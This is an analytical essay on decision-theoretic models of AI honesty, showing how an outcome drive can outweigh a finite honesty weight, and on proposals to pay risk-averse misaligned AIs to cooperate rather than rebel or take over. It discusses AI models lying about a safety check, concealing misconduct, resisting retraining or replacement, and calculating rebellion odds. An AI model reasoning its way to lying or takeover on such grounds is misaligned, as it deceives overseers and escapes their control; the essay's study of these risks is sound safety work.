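# Bounding an AI model's outcome-based motivation so that honesty is never outweighed

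## What does it mean for outcomes to outweigh honesty?

Developers want an AI model to get results and to tell the truth. These aims usually agree, but sometimes a false statement would help with a task, and the model's choice then depends on how much weight it gives each aim. If the weight of results can grow without limit while the weight of honesty stays fixed, some result will be valuable enough that the model will lie to get it. A developer can respond by making honesty count for more or by limiting how much results can count. To work out when such a limit is enough, we need to measure results and honesty on a common scale, and the usual tool for that comes from decision theory, the formal study of choice.

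### Expected utility

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the tool with a bet on a fair coin. Heads wins £10 and tails loses £4. Half of 10 minus half of 4 is 3, so the bet has an expected monetary value of £3. Expected utility theory keeps the method and changes the ingredients. Utility, a number for how desirable the chooser finds an outcome, replaces money, since money is not all that matters in a decision. Credences, the chooser's own degrees of belief, replace objective chances, which a chooser seldom knows. For an act *a*:

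EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, *s*. Cr(*s*) is the credence in *s*, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the chooser does *a* in *s*. An expected utility maximiser picks the act with the highest sum.

The argument about honesty applies even if a model doesn't do this arithmetic internally. Bales distinguishes the claim that a system contains explicit credences and utilities from the weaker claim that it acts as if it did. The argument relies only on the weaker claim, which is enough to predict behaviour.

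### The outcome drive and the honesty drive

A model's outcome drive is the part of its motivation that favours actions for their expected results. A model with only this drive might still tell the truth most of the time, because people discover lies and then stop trusting the liar, which makes later tasks harder. But this reason for honesty also depends on results, so it disappears when there is no risk of discovery.

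The honesty drive is the part that counts against an action because it is a lie, or is meant to mislead, whatever the results. Expected utility can accommodate it, since a utility function may attach value to acts as well as to their consequences. The simplest version is

U = V − *h*·L

where V measures how good the outcome is, L equals 1 if the act is a lie and 0 if it is not, and *h* is the weight of one lie.

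From here on, the honesty drive weighs only the lie a model is about to tell, so L doesn't count other people's lies or the model's own future lies. Suppose an assistant can tell one lie that will stop three other people from lying. If it is motivated to minimise the number of lies in the world, it will tell the lie. Honesty for that assistant is a quantity to maximise, and so belongs to the outcome drive. If the assistant's honesty instead limits its own acts, it puts the weight *h* on the lie it is about to tell, and the other three lies enter, if at all, through V. The same applies to the assistant's own future lies. A model that tried to minimise its lifetime total of lies could have a reason to lie today, if the lie protected it from retraining that would make it less truthful.

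Philosophers call a limit on one's own acts a side constraint. A strict side constraint admits no exceptions. A finite *h* is weaker, because a large enough gain in outcomes would outweigh it.

### The safety check

A manager asks a model whether anyone ran the safety check on a project. The model knows that nobody did. Answering "yes" would raise the chance that the project goes ahead by 10 percentage points, say from 60% to 70%. The project is worth *x* units to the outcome drive if it goes ahead and nothing otherwise. The lie counts against answering "yes" with a weight of *h* = 2 on the same scale.

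With value linear in *x*, the truthful answer has an expected utility of 0.6*x* and the lie has 0.7*x* − 2. Lying is therefore better by 0.1*x* − 2, which doesn't depend on the original 60%. The model tells the truth when *x* is below 20, is indifferent at 20, and lies when *x* is above 20.

| Value of the project (*x*) | Expected gain from the lie (0.1*x*) | Weight of the lie (*h*) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
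| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | truthful |
| 15 | 1.5 | 2 | truthful |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 50 | 5 | 2 | lie |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2 | lie |

Only the project differs between rows; the lie and the weight on honesty stay the same. An evaluator who tested this model on projects worth up to 15 units would record perfect honesty. The evaluator could infer only that *h* is greater than 1.5, which is a poor basis for trusting the model with a project worth 50.

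In general, let δ be the probability shift, meaning how much the lie changes the chance of the outcome. The outcome outweighs honesty when δ*x* > *h*, or *x* > *h*/δ. For any fixed *h* and any δ above zero, *h*/δ is finite, so if *x* has no upper limit, some *x* exceeds it, and there the model lies. Giving honesty a hundred times the weight raises the threshold in the example from 20 to 2,000, and also cutting the probability shift to a tenth of a percentage point raises it to 200,000, but a large enough *x* still exceeds it. V need not be linear, because any V that grows without bound eventually exceeds *h*/δ. The argument also covers losses, since a lie that makes a loss of *x* units 10 percentage points less likely adds the same 0.1*x*.

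The proof fixes *h* first and then looks for an *x*. To choose an *h* bigger than any stakes a model would ever face, developers would need to know how large those stakes could get, and they don't. The *x* in the sum is also the model's own estimate, so a user who convinces the model that a fortune depends on its answer raises the stakes used in its choice, whether or not the claim is true.

### A case from September 2026

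This worry has already arisen with a commercial model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model had also become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

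We would expect roughly this combination of more finished work and less reliable reports of it if training had strengthened the outcome drive and left *h* unchanged. We would also expect it from a model that keeps poor track of its own actions. Both accounts rest on the Journal's reporting, and neither gives enough detail to distinguish the two explanations.

### Is a trained network a sum of drives?

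A language model is a very large set of numerical parameters that training adjusts, and no engineer writes an *h* into it. The sum of weighted drives is a simplification rather than a literal description, and it is fair to ask how the simplification is useful.

Bales points out that any system can be described as maximising expected utility if we assign positive utility to exactly what it does and zero to everything else. Such a description rules nothing out until someone constrains the utility function. The two-drive model does constrain it, and has the merit that it can be wrong. It implies that raising the stakes of a lie never makes the truth more likely. It also implies that chance and size trade off against each other, so adding 10 percentage points to the chance of success of a project worth 50 should tempt an AI model exactly as much as adding 50 points to that of a project worth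 10. Finally, it requires *h* to stay constant relative to V across settings.

Some evidence suggests that language models have preferences over outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described states of the world, then fitted a utility to each state. In larger models, the utilities fitted the choices better, and the value placed on a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). However, these were stated preferences about imaginary situations, and later work has cast doubt on them.

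*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested the safety-check example's assumption that more of a good thing counts for more. The study used seven versions of each of 100 statements, running from less to more of whatever made the statement attractive, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should never pick a statement less often as it improves. Across variants of GPT-5.4, between 25% and 74% of the resulting curves met this standard. The test is strict, since one small reversal fails a whole curve, and models did better when they reasoned before answering. Still, a model that sometimes picks an option less often when it gets better has no clean threshold at *x* = 20. The weights may also change with context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the deployment context left the overall ranking of 50 outcomes mostly stable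 but changed the exchange rates between them by large factors, so an *h* measured in one product may be wrong in another.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with this picture. It also found that fitted utilities predict a model's choices, with a mean accuracy of 0.944 on held-out pairs. Seven models were then given writing tasks framed as a competition and told that, if their piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect it. A model's stated preferences may therefore have little effect on what it does. The study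 measured effort rather than lying, and an assigned goal may motivate a model more than a promised donation does. Even so, a questionnaire is not a sound way to estimate a model's *x*.

The evidence on honesty itself is more supportive. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. Models that had to answer immediately favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and the probability of honesty tended to fall as the potential loss grew, which is the direction the two-drive model predicts.

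The decline was gradual, whereas the table above shows a sudden switch. Adding random noise to the comparison between lying and honesty, like the noise in Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities, makes the switch gradual too. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the chance of a lie is Φ((0.1*x* − 2)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With σ = 1, the model lies about 16% of the time at *x* = 10, half the time at the original threshold of *x* = 20, and 84% of the time at *x* = 30.

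Fixed weights alone do not explain some of Yuan and colleagues' other findings. Reasoning before the answer made models more honest although the stakes had not changed, and deceptive answers flipped far more easily than honest ones when the researchers reworded the question or sampled again. The experiment was also limited to what models recommend to a person, which may differ from what they do when they act themselves.

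A falling curve suggests that advantage causes lying but does not establish it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit it. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and hide the fact, though it has no preference for deception. Shkolnikov proposes comparing false answers that protect the gains, such as denying a trade that took place, with false answers that don't, such as confessing to a trade that never happened. If a model favours only the profitable falsehood, that is evidence that the profit matters. A test must also rule out ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) places agents between a user who is owed something and a company that would prefer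 not to pay, and verifies that the agent knows about the entitlement before scoring a denial as a lie. Deception varied substantially across the eighteen models and across domains, so there is no single *h* for all language models.

There is also slight evidence that the threat of consequences reduces lying more than appeals do. In the simulated marketplace of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), seller agents under competitive pressure kept inventing product attributes despite polite requests, strict orders and ethical appeals. Only a warning that spelled out a reputation penalty helped much. With that warning, fabrication rates fell to 48% and 43% in two models but were still 81% and 72% in two others.

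A convincing experiment on the safety check would combine these precautions by confirming that the model knows nobody ran the check, varying *x* and δ separately, and including a version in which somebody did run it and a false "no" gains nothing. If the point of even odds then moved in line with *h*/δ, the result would support the weighted-drives model. The existing evidence supports a looser claim, that how much honesty would sacrifice affects how often some models favour it. This is enough to take the threshold seriously as a risk, but too little to calculate where it lies in any actual system.

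### Ways to limit the outcome drive

The remedies all leave *h* as it is and change how the model treats outcomes. A bounded utility function keeps every *x* between a fixed minimum and maximum, however good or bad the outcome. Satisficing accepts any option that reaches a set target instead of searching for the best one. A quantilizer limits optimisation by picking at random from the best fraction *q* of what a trusted baseline would do. Small-probability discounting treats probabilities below some threshold as zero, so an outcome with a δ below that threshold adds nothing, however large *x* is.

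Whether training can give a language model any of these properties is a separate, empirical question. The bounded utility function must first meet an arithmetic requirement called the dominance condition, which is that the weight of one lie exceeds the largest gain the outcome drive can ever register.

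## Does a bounded utility function keep honesty ahead at any stakes?

Whether a bounded utility function keeps a model honest depends on how the gap between its highest value (the ceiling) and its lowest (the floor) compares with *h*, the weight of one lie.

### The dominance condition

Call the ceiling *M*, the floor *m* and the range *R* = *M* − *m*. The model must either tell the truth or lie. After the lie, the expected value of V can't be higher than *M*, and after the truth it can't be lower than *m*, so

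E[V | lie] − E[V | truth] ≤ *M* − *m* = *R*

The lie also carries a penalty of *h*. If *h* > *R*, lying is worse than telling the truth for every possible outcome and every set of probabilities. This inequality is the dominance condition in symbols. It includes neither the stakes *x* nor the probability shift δ, so developers who could establish it would not need to forecast how much might depend on a model's answer.

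This condition is demanding, because a model that meets it would rather tell the truth and be certain of the worst outcome than lie and be certain of the best. Bounding the utility function doesn't guarantee this by itself, because the condition depends on the ratio of *h* to *R*. Utility has no natural unit, and multiplying the whole of U by a thousand changes none of the model's choices. A cap of 1 on the outcome drive therefore means little until we know *h* on the same scale.

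If *h* is smaller than *R*, there are possible choices in which the model lies. If a lie would change the outcome from almost certainly near the floor to almost certainly near the ceiling, it gains almost *R*, which is more than *h*. Most lies gain much less. A lie that moves a probability of δ from a bad outcome to a good one gains at most δ*R*, so *h* > δ*R* is enough to prevent it.

Valuing each extra unit less than the one before does not guarantee a bound. Suppose V = ln(1 + *x*), which rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. In the safety check, where δ = 0.1 and *h* = 2, the model still lies once ln(1 + *x*) exceeds 20. That happens when *x* is about 485 million, compared with 20 for the linear drive.

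*Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (Muller and Marwala, 2019) reviews the St Petersburg game, which raised the same difficulty in the eighteenth century. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, doubling with each further throw. Each possible ending adds half a ducat to the expected payment, so the expected payment is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility is the logarithm of money, which makes the game's expected utility finite. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that this isn't enough, because prizes can grow fast enough to make expected utility infinite again. If heads on throw *k* pays e^(2^*k*) ducats, the logarithm of the prize is 2^*k* and its probability is 1/2^*k*, so each possible ending adds one unit of expected utility.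 Expected utility stays finite for all such games only if there is a limit on utility or on the number of throws. A model with a logarithmic outcome drive would therefore lie for even a small chance to play Menger's version, however large a finite weight it gave to honesty.

### A ceiling of 1 and a ceiling of 10

Returning to the manager's question, let a project that goes ahead be worth

V = *c*(1 − e^(−*x*/20))

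and let one that fails be worth nothing. The ceiling is *c*. Value climbs quickly at first and then levels off, reaching 63% of the ceiling at *x* = 20, 95% at *x* = 60 and over 99% at *x* = 100. The weight of a lie is still 2.

With *c* = 1, the range is 1 and the dominance condition holds. Even a lie that turned certain failure into certain success would gain less than 1, so the model never lies.

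With *c* = 10, the condition fails, but the bound still has an effect. A false "yes" that adds 10 percentage points gains 0.92 when *x* = 50 and just under 1 when *x* = 1,000, where the linear drive registered 5 and 100. Size has almost stopped mattering, and the model answers this question truthfully for a project of any value. The trouble comes from lies that make more difference. The model lies when

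10δ(1 − e^(−*x*/20)) > 2

which no *x* can satisfy if δ is 0.2 or less. Above 0.2, the model lies whenever *x* is greater than −20 ln(1 − 0.2/δ).

| Probability shift (δ) | Limit of the gain as *x* grows (10δ) | The model lies when *x* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | never |
| 0.2 | 2 | never |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 |

So a bounded drive can still outweigh honesty, even at fairly ordinary stakes. Because of the bound, a user gains almost nothing by inflating the project's size *x* from a thousand to a billion. But the user can still exaggerate δ by persuading the model that everything depends on its answer. An evaluator would also miss the problem if every test question shifted the odds by 10 points, however large the imagined stakes.

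Noise in the model's comparisons weakens the guarantee somewhat. With noise of standard deviation 1, the *c* = 1 model would lie about 3% of the time in the original safety check for a very valuable project, and up to 16% of the time if its answer settled the matter completely. With an unbounded drive, the probability of lying would approach 100% as *x* grows. Even with a bounded drive, *h* should exceed *R* by several times the noise's standard deviation, because a model whose *h* is only slightly larger than *R* would still lie often.

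### Several bounded drives add up

V may add together several things that a model cares about. Suppose the model wants the project to go ahead, the manager to be pleased and to avoid being replaced by another model, and each of these drives runs from 0 to 1. No single drive could outweigh *h* = 2, but one false "yes" might serve all three. If the lie took each drive from near 0 to near 1, V would rise by almost 3, and the model would lie. If each drive would end at either 0 or 1, and lying raised the probability of a 1 by the same amount for each, the model would lie once that amount exceeded two thirds.

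The condition for *n* separate drives is therefore

*h* > *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ

A developer who compared each drive with *h* separately would approve all three and miss the problem. The developer also needs a complete list of drives, because any unnoticed drive adds its own range to the sum, and a single unbounded drive makes the sum unbounded however tightly the others are capped.

A single kind of drive can add up in the same way if the cap applies to each project separately. If one false statement about a shared safety procedure raises the chances of ten projects by 30 percentage points each, and the ceiling is 1 per project, the lie can gain nearly 3 in expected utility. Bounding the total would be safer, as in *c*(1 − e^(−(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/20)), which has a range of *c* for any number of projects.

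### Hard caps and smooth caps

The exponential curve is a smooth cap, which approaches its ceiling without ever reaching it. A hard cap rises normally until it reaches the ceiling, then stays flat. For example, V = min(*x*/2, 10) starts with the same slope as the *c* = 10 curve and reaches its ceiling of 10 at *x* = 20. The two curves have the same range, so the dominance condition is the same for both, but the models start lying at different stakes. For a lie with δ = 0.3, the hard-capped model starts lying at about *x* = 13, whereas the smoothly capped one doesn't until 22 because its curve has already begun to flatten.

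Above the cap, the hard-capped model instead has the weaker incentive to lie. It is indifferent between a guaranteed project worth 20 and a guaranteed project worth 2,000, so even a very weak honesty drive would stop it from lying to swap one for the other. The smooth model's utility always rises with the project's value, although by *x* = 200 less than 0.0005 of its 10 units is left to gain.

Both caps limit the value of success, but a model close to its ceiling still has a reason to make success more certain. Suppose it is 99% sure of an outcome worth 10, for an expected value of 9.9. Another round of checks that raised the chance to 99.9% would add 0.09. If the model has no reason to avoid the checks, it will carry them out, and it will then have a reason to look for a third round, more computing power, or some way to stop people interfering. An *h* of 2 easily prevents a lie told for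 a gain of 0.09, but it has no effect on measures that don't involve lying, since L = 0 for all of them. Restraining those measures would take a separate penalty on effort or resource use.

### Paying a risk-averse AI to cooperate

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend a bounded curve for a different purpose. They worry about a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals that its developers didn't intend, which might try to escape human control. Developers could pay it to cooperate, but an AI that values resources linearly and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return. The remedy they suggest is to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and compute, ideally with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

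*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth, which includes the present value of the payments it expects, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. This is the project curve with *c* = 1 and α in place of 1/20. Utility has a ceiling of 1, but it has no floor if losses can take the AI's wealth below zero.

Their main example sets α at 0.01, with wealth in dollars. Rebellion succeeds with probability 50% and brings unlimited resources, or fails and leaves the AI with nothing. Cooperation earns a payment of *x* dollars, but the AI gives the developers only a 51% chance of keeping their word. Since utility never exceeds 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01*x*)), so the AI prefers it when

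e^(−0.01*x*) < 0.01/0.51, or *x* > 100 ln 51 ≈ 393.2

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued resources linearly and was equally doubtful of the promise would need to be offered 98% of the universe.

More generally, if *p* is the AI's credence that cooperation will earn the payment and *r* is its credence that rebellion will succeed, the payment must exceed

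(1/α) ln(*p*/(*p* − *r*))

The logarithm keeps the price small unless *p* and *r* are extremely close. At *p* = 90% and *r* = 50% the price is $81, and at *p* = 50.1% it is only $622. If *p* is not above *r*, no payment is enough, because rebellion offers at least as good a chance of nearly full utility.

Here, as in the *c* = 10 version of the safety check, the bound makes the size of the stakes almost irrelevant, so the decision depends almost entirely on the probabilities. Thornley and MacAskill also apply this to bribery. In their example, the AI prefers a developer's offer of $394 that it considers 51% credible to an outsider's offer of the whole universe that it considers at most 50% credible.

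The choice of α has a wide margin for error. At one millionth, the AI is close to risk-neutral over sums of around $1,000, yet about $3.94 million would buy its cooperation against the same 50% chance of rebellion. But a very high α is dangerous because the AI then values a small sum almost as much as a large one and prefers whichever is more certain. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. At α = 0.01 the AI cooperates, but by the formula above for *u* it would steal once α passed about 0.07.

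### Honesty for sale

Thornley and MacAskill would pay AIs to disclose their goals. Developers would promise the AI a modest sum and let it spend the money on almost anything, subject to vetting. A misaligned AI that accepted would reveal its goals by spending the money on what it wanted, such as making paperclips. Developers could then take precautions and study it. They could pay less for smaller services. If completing a piece of safety research would reduce the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, developers would need to pay it $1.99, whereas a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe.

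This calculation doesn't include *h*, so the scheme could get a confession out of an AI that attached no weight at all to honesty. That makes it attractive as a second line of defence, but it is also why the scheme can't replace an honesty drive. Developers can reward a true answer over a false one only if they can tell them apart, and a lie that nobody will ever discover earns the same payment as the truth. Thornley and MacAskill discuss this problem for research that is hard to evaluate. They suggest delaying payment until people can judge the work, auditing a sample in depth, and having another AI criticise it. Those methods would help with the safety check, since the manager could eventually find out whether anyone had run it. They would help much less with a question about the AI's own reasons for a decision.

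The other limit is that the AI must think payment more likely than a successful rebellion. A powerful AI that was nearly certain of success could not be much more certain of anything else, least of all a promise from the people it was about to overpower. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but hope that less powerful AIs will come first, including the same AI earlier in its training, and that developers can pay those to help align their successors. Such an AI might suspect that an apparent opportunity to escape is a test, or that a monitor will catch it. Payment could work even if the AI expected rebellion to succeed, as long as it was more confident of being paid. This is reasonable, but the protection stops working just when the stakes are highest. The dominance condition has no such limit, because *h* > *R* holds even when δ = 1.

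### Satisfying cheap preferences

Alex Mallen has a related proposal that doesn't require developers to train a particular utility curve into the AI. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) notes that some unintended preferences are easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score from the program that grades its work. Developers can award that score as long as they don't catch the AI doing anything dangerous. Mallen compares such preferences to hunger. Wanting food is compatible with being a good person, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

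To decide how much to give, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward S and a gamble with a 99% chance of the outcome it most wants among those that are cheap to provide, and a neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent. If the neutral outcome has utility 0 and the best cheap outcome has utility 1, S is then worth 0.99. An AI that assigns probability *q* to the developers keeping their promise expects 0.99*q* from cooperating, so it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than 0.99*q*. With *q* = 90%, the threshold is about 89%.

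Thornley and MacAskill's AI would accept a small payment because training had changed its attitude to resources, whereas Mallen looks for preferences the AI already has that take little to satisfy. The two schemes have the same main weaknesses, because each fails if the AI is confident enough of success or distrusts the promise enough. Mallen's scheme also depends on developers discovering the AI's preferences, which may be difficult. In an informal trial with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of February 2026, he offered a $50 charitable donation as the guaranteed option. The model mostly denied having preferences of the relevant kind, and in one of the two conversations it declined both options. Two conversations are very little evidence, and Mallen says the wording of one offer was faulty, but they illustrate how developers could fail to find a preference to satisfy if an AI doesn't reveal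 what it wants.

Satisfying one drive also changes the balance among the rest. In the good case, an assistant cuts corners only because it wants a high score, and once it has the score, its wish to be helpful takes over. In the bad case, 90% of the AI's motivation is cheaply satisfied and 10% is a drive for power. Satisfying the 90% leaves the drive for power dominant, although the AI still has a reward to lose if it gets caught. Mallen requires that the remaining misaligned drives not come close to outweighing the risk of being caught. This condition also sums over drives, but with fear of detection in place of the *h* in the dominance condition. *Risk-Averse AIs* makes a similar point about paying AIs in artificial "points" that developers control. An AI might value points with sharply diminishing returns and still care linearly about paperclips, so its desire for points would offer little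 protection. The proposal therefore concerns real resources, which are useful for almost any goal.

Under both schemes, a weak honesty drive can prevent lies told to gain more, but not always lies told to avoid a loss. Once the α = 0.01 AI is confident of payments with a present value of $394, its utility is about 0.98, so no prize can add more than 0.02. An honesty drive with *h* = 0.5 fails the dominance condition, since the range from zero wealth upwards is 1, but it still outweighs the gain from any lie told to get more. Losing the payments, however, would lower the AI's utility by 0.98. If it has done something that would end its wages, it will lie when a denial raises its chance of keeping them by more than about 51 percentage points, because the expected gain then exceeds 0.5. Payments that depend on not being caught therefore encourage an AI to behave well beforehand but to cover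 up any misconduct afterwards. The remedy within the scheme is to ensure that confession pays better than concealment, for instance by letting an AI that reports its own misconduct keep most of its income.

### Is it coherent to care so little about large outcomes?

Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything is compatible with the standard test of coherence, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms, even though it looks irrational and one might expect a sophisticated AI to change its mind. An agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness) and must not rank them in a circle (transitivity). If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles must not reverse its preference between them (independence). None of these axioms requires utility to keep rising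 with money. An agent that maximises the expected value of a CARA function satisfies all four, so it is immune to the usual money pumps, which are sequences of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leave it worse off for certain.

A model with a bounded V and a finite *h* passes the same test. This gives the dominance condition an advantage over lexicographic priority, under which honesty comes first and outcomes only break ties. Lexicographic priority violates continuity because better outcomes can never make up for even the smallest chance of lying. With *c* = 1 and *h* = 2, the model never chooses a definite lie over the truth, but it is indifferent between being honest and certain to fail, and being certain to succeed with an even chance of having lied. The drawback of coherence is that uncertainty about whether a statement is a lie reduces the weight against making it.

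Thornley and MacAskill also argue that a reflective agent would keep CARA preferences. Some kinds of risk aversion seem to undermine themselves, since an agent can reject each gamble in a long series and yet prefer accepting them all. A CARA agent that rejects each of a set of independent gambles also rejects the whole set. Such an agent doesn't become more willing to take monetary gambles as it gets richer, because its existing wealth *w* multiplies every possible change in utility by the same factor, e^(−α*w*), which leaves its ranking of the gambles unchanged. Thornley and MacAskill concede that a real AI could only approximate this behaviour and might therefore be exploitable. They reply that limited computing power would cause the same problem under any preferences, so it gives the AI no reason to abandon CARA.

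That argument removes one motive for change, the discovery of an inconsistency. People also revise their values because they come to think them mistaken, and an AI capable of moral philosophy might do the same even if its values had always been consistent. Thornley and MacAskill themselves call these preferences unwise. An AI that agreed with them could adopt an equally consistent utility function with a much higher ceiling.

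A further difficulty is that if the AI wants money only for what it can buy, its curve over dollars depends on its beliefs about the world as well as its values. Suppose it came to believe that a struggle for control was coming, in which modest resources would be useless and a large amount would be decisive. Extra dollars near that threshold would become more valuable to it, and it would start gambling to reach the threshold, although its final goals had not changed. This example is extreme, because modest payments would still appeal to the AI if it thought they might do some good even without victory, but it shows that stable final goals aren't enough to keep the curve over money fixed. The dominance condition is less vulnerable to this problem, since new beliefs about what money buys can't push V above its ceiling or below its floor. The condition would still fail if reflection led the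 model to raise that ceiling or to care less about lying, and the axioms permit both.

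## Does the bound hold when a lie would prevent a disaster?

So far the manager's project has either succeeded or come to nothing. Suppose it could also end in an accident. This time somebody ran the safety check and the project passed, but the model believes the check missed a fault. A false "no" from the model would stop the project. The lie is meant to avert a loss, and a ceiling on utility doesn't limit how much a loss can count.

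### Losses under a one-sided bound

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained language models towards CARA and wrote its utility function as

*u*(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*)

with *x* in dollars. This is the earlier CARA curve lowered by 1, which changes none of the agent's choices. Utility is −1 at $0 and approaches 0 as *x* grows, so all gains above $0 are together worth 1. At −$500 utility is about −148. Avoiding a $500 loss is therefore worth about 147, far more than any prize.

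Suppose that the model values the company's money in this way, with the present position counted as $0, and that a lie still has a weight of *h* = 2. The gain from a lie can then outweigh honesty if the lie averts a loss, but not if it makes a profit. The table compares this model with one that has a linear drive of 0.01 per dollar, which matches the CARA curve's slope at $0.

| Loss the lie might avert | Value of averting it for certain (CARA) | CARA model lies if the probability shift exceeds | Linear model lies if the shift exceeds |
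|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.7 | never | never |
| $500 | 147 | 1.4% | 40% |
| $1,000 | 22,025 | 0.009% | 20% |
| $2,000 | 485 million | 0.0000004% | 10% |

When a lie could prevent a loss, the model with a ceiling is much less honest than the model with no bounds. The last CARA threshold, for a $2,000 loss, is about one in 243 million, so the model would lie even if it thought the user's claim that only a lie could prevent the loss was almost certainly false.

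The position of zero matters. If *x* is the AI's own wealth and it holds $1,000, losing $500 lowers its utility by only 0.007, and losing everything lowers it by less than 1. A payment scheme whose worst penalty is the end of the AI's wages stays within that range, but harm to other people has no natural limit.

CARA training deliberately makes the chance of loss decisive. One question in the benchmark that Dhoot and colleagues used gives the model a balance of $70,000 and a choice between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The first is the correct CARA answer, although its expected gain is $14,280 and the second's is $678,800.

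### A floor as well as a ceiling

Let *v* be the value of things as they stand. The most a lie can gain by improving on *v* is *M* − *v*, and the most it can gain by preventing a deterioration is *v* − *m*. A developer might check that *h* exceeds each of these, but one lie can do both, so the dominance condition has to cover their sum:

*h* > (*M* − *v*) + (*v* − *m*) = *M* − *m*

If the ceiling is 1.5 above the present and the floor is 1.5 below it, an *h* of 2 would pass both separate checks, yet a lie could gain almost 3. Developers don't need to know how good the model thinks its present situation is, because *v* cancels. They do need a floor, since without one *M* − *m* is infinite and no finite *h* is enough.

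A floor conflicts with risk aversion. A curve that is risk-averse everywhere gets steeper as losses grow, so if it has a positive slope *s* at some point, each further unit of loss lowers the curve by at least *s*. If losses are unlimited, the curve therefore has no floor. It can have one if losses stop at some fixed point, as they do for an AI that can lose only what it owns. Otherwise, a curve with a floor must get flatter as losses grow, which makes the model willing to gamble with large losses.

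### Rebelling to prevent a catastrophe

An AI with no floor also has an apparent reason to rebel, because a successful takeover would let it push the chance of a catastrophe (an outcome with extremely low utility) towards zero. Thornley and MacAskill argue in *Risk-Averse AIs* that such an AI would still accept modest payments to cooperate, since making a catastrophe less severe is worth almost as much to it as preventing one.

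The paper's example is an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. A dollar can make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. The AI has the same CARA utility function as before, but applied to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

As in the payment example, rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and cooperation has a 51% chance of earning a payment that buys 394 blue paperclips. The AI also faces an independent 20% risk of a catastrophe, 2,000 red paperclips, which only a successful rebellion would prevent. If the AI rebels, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%. If it cooperates, the chance remains 20%, but it gets paid in 10.2 of those 20 percentage points, and the 394 blue paperclips then remove about 98% of the catastrophe's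 disutility. If an unmitigated catastrophe has a disutility of 1, the expected disutility is 0.1 for rebellion and 0.098 + 0.102 × 0.0194, or about 0.09998, for cooperation, so the AI cooperates by a very small margin.

In general, when the possible catastrophe is very large, the payment must exceed

(1/α) ln(*P*ₘ/(*P*ᵣ − *P*꜀))

where *P*ₘ is the chance of a mitigated catastrophe if the AI cooperates, and *P*ᵣ and *P*꜀ are the chances of an unmitigated one if it rebels and if it cooperates. In the example this is 100 ln(0.102/0.002), or about 393.2, the same price as when there was no risk of catastrophe.

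The argument works only if the AI can buy something that offsets the catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill expect that it could do so by promoting its values a little in the near term. An AI would have less reason to cooperate if it expected the catastrophe to happen before it was paid, or to destroy whatever it had bought.

The argument also gives little protection against lying, since the AI still receives its payment if the lie goes undetected. Even after the payment has mitigated the catastrophe, an undetected lie that cuts the chance of 2,000 red paperclips by one percentage point gains the paperclip AI about 94,000 units, which makes an *h* of 2 negligible.

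### Disobedience and welfare

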